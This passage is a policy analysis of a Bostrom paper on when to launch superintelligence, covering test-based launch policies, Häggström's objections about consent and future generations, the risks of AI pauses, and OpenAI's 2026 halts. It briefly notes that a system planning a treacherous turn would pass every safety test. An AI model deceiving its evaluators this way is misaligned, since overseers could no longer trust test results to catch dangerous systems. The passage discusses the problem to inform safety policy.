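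With tests available, people no longer have to fix a launch date in advance. They can launch early if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it fails. Bostrom calculates the best policy for the same eight scenarios as before. After five years of Phase 1 at 10% a year, the average pause is 4.7 months for a system that began with a 1% risk, and 5.6 years for one that began with 99%. Averaged over all seven, testing lengthens the pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. (His text gives the system one of the seven risks when Phase 2 begins, but these averages come out only if Phase 1 work has already reduced them.)

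Testing can make the launch slightly riskier. With no Phase 1 and faster progress in subphase 2c, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People still gain overall, because they don't wait years for a system that was already fairly safe.

In the model, a more dangerous system always fails tests more often. The results therefore leave out a system planning a treacherous turn, which would pass every test and which the policy would launch as quickly as the safest one. The results show how useful tests are if the tests work, but people would still need a separate argument, such as a safety case, that they do. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on a bad result.

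### Whose lives count?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the accelerationist position he finds in the paper abhorrent. He objects most that it considers only people alive today, which is out of character for a philosopher known partly for stressing the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He regards the paper's statement that other perspectives are left for later work as a "deniability clause". If an author publishes the case for haste first and a superintelligence arrives before the other perspectives are published, readers will have seen only part of the analysis.

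Häggström also argues that the model replaces what people want with an estimate of their well-being. He suspects that an ordinary person would not accept a 95%, 20%, or even 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He finds it shocking that the paper does not discuss consent. He thinks launching a superintelligence should require the agreement of a solid majority of people on Earth, but not of everyone, since that would amount to a ban.

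He is right that the model sometimes favours an immediate launch at a 95% risk, but this is an extreme case in which safety work makes no progress. In the same case, never launching is best if people discount later years at 3%. The objection about consent is harder to answer. A surgical patient decides whether to have the operation, while a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, most of whom nobody had asked.

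Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar points, and Bostrom replied to several of them. One said that, by the same reasoning, every previous generation should have staked humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Another predicted that people would quote the slogans and forget the restrictions. When a critic said the central assumption should be more prominent, Bostrom asked whether it could be more prominent than in the title, which includes the subtitle "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". The Marginal Revolution blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduced the abstract and used the title without the subtitle.

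Bostrom answered that he doesn't think this perspective is correct, all things considered. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views each get some weight, and thinks it useful to work out what each view implies. He pointed out that his earlier papers did this for the view that counts all future people. He answered an objection related to consent by saying that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it. He also argued that governments come closer to serving only their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on current services than on preventing climate change.

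The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. That seems right, and even a modest concern for later generations changes the results a great deal. Another reader suggested assuming that people now alive would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula puts the best launch time for people now alive at 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. If they accept the 10% loss, they can wait almost 20 years, and the risk falls to about 6%.

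The model also does not account for how deaths are distributed. According to a footnote, the probability of catastrophe can instead stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader noticed that a launch certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would then come out slightly better than no launch, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Few people would approve of such a launch, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide on its own, even for people who care only about those now alive.

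### How a pause can backfire

The best date in a model is of little use if nobody can bring it about. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. They fall into a few groups:

- **The timing goes wrong.** People find an early pause pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped, or a short pause hardens into a permanent ban.
- **The work continues.** Developers move it to less scrupulous countries, governments exempt their armed forces, or parties to a treaty cheat and accuse one another of cheating.
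- **The danger grows during the pause.** People remain exposed to existing AI and other threats without the help of better AI. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends.
- **Politics gets worse.** Badly designed rules crowd out real safety work, the economy shrinks, and rivalry between states increases. Governments build an oppressive system of enforcement. Some campaigners turn to violence, AI companies unite to play down the risk, and people stop listening to warnings if no disaster follows.

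He gives no probabilities for any of these, so the length of the list is weak evidence that a pause would do more harm than good. Reducing one danger can also increase another, as when strict enforcement makes cheating harder but the oppressive system more likely. He accepts that a failed campaign could do some good, for example by persuading governments to fund safety research as a milder alternative.

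How likely these failures are depends on who does the pausing. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but is more likely to shift work to the military or to continue after it has served its purpose. An international ban could avoid some of these problems if inspectors could verify it, but if it became permanent, development could not continue anywhere. He sees some promise in a more limited agreement in which American and Chinese projects suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

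The easiest pause to arrange is therefore also the shortest. He estimates that the leading developer is now a few months ahead. At his rates, a three-month pause would reduce a 50% risk to 37%, while a pause of 1.3 years, long enough to gain the whole windfall from the first two subphases, would reduce it to 26%.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted some of its work in August and September 2026, but none of the halts quite matched the pause in the model. In August it held back its largest planned training run, which in Bostrom's terms was a pause in Phase 1, when he expects waiting to achieve least. If a risk were falling by 10% a year, a two-week pause would lower it by 0.4% of its size. At the peak rate of subphase 2a, the same pause would lower it by only about 4.5%.

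That probably undervalues what OpenAI did. It had a specific failure to study, the Hugging Face break-in, and closed gaps it had not known about. This is more like a small windfall than ordinary early research. Whether the gain lasts depends on how closely the next systems resemble the ones that failed.

The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra fits the model better because OpenAI based it on tests, as a policy that responds to evidence should. It was also a comparatively easy decision, since the tests detected the problem and OpenAI was already selling another model.

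OpenAI's complaint that pausing had put it at a disadvantage illustrates why a developer can give up only so much of its lead. A company that can't tell how careful its competitors are has good reason to keep its pauses short.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has since called for "an extra year or two", a change of emphasis from his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Häggström attacked along with Bostrom's paper for insisting on pressing ahead. On Bostrom's assumptions, when the extra time comes matters more than whether it lasts one year or two. If it comes before the system exists, with the risk falling by 10% a year, one year would reduce a 50% risk to 45% and two years to about 40%. If it comes immediately after the system exists, one year would reduce the risk to 28% and two years to 25%. But developers can't be sure of getting a pause then, because that is when the first to launch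 has the most to gain, so an earlier year may be worth taking even if researchers achieve less in it.

### What advance work buys

The value of solving problems early depends on how long people can wait once the system exists. Suppose, under the simple rule, that safety research reduces the risk at a rate of *g* = 1, or about 63% a year, from that point on. Suppose also that work done in advance has already halved the risk by then, from 50% to 25%.

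If people can wait as long as they like, they launch when the risk reaches 2.4%, with or without the advance work. The work therefore doesn't make the launch safer, but it shortens the wait of about three years by about eight months. Counting deaths during the wait and the risk at launch, it raises the average person's chance of surviving until after a successful launch only from 90.5% to 92%.

If a rival is close behind and people can wait only three months, advance work cuts the risk at launch from about 39% to about 19% and raises the chance of surviving from 61% to 80%. The same research is worth about twelve times as much as when people could wait freely, because nobody has time to do it afterwards.

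For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the contrast is sharper. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, saving eight months adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the odds of survival, while the gain in the three-month case is still about 19 points. Bostrom's 2015 claim that solving more in advance improves the odds is therefore strongest where people expect a race and weak where they can rely on a long pause.

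The kind of advance work also matters. Some of it lowers the risk directly, for example by supplying a training method that already works, and some makes later research faster, for example by supplying better tools for reading a system's internal states. If people can wait freely, doubling the speed of research from *g* = 1 to *g* = 2 saves about 14 months, while halving the risk saves eight. If they have only three months, doubling the speed lowers the risk at launch from 39% to 30%, while halving the risk lowers it to 19%. To match that 19%, the tools would have to make research almost four times as fast.

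A short deadline therefore favours methods that are ready to use over tools that need time to produce results, but ready-made methods are also more likely to depend on the architecture. Suppose researchers prepare a method for present designs, and there is a 25% chance that the decisive system will have such a design. If it does, the method halves the risk; otherwise it has no effect. With three months to wait, the method lowers the expected risk at launch from 39% to 34%. This is only a quarter of the benefit it would have if the decisive system were certain to have a present design, but it still reduces the chance of a catastrophe by about 5 percentage points.
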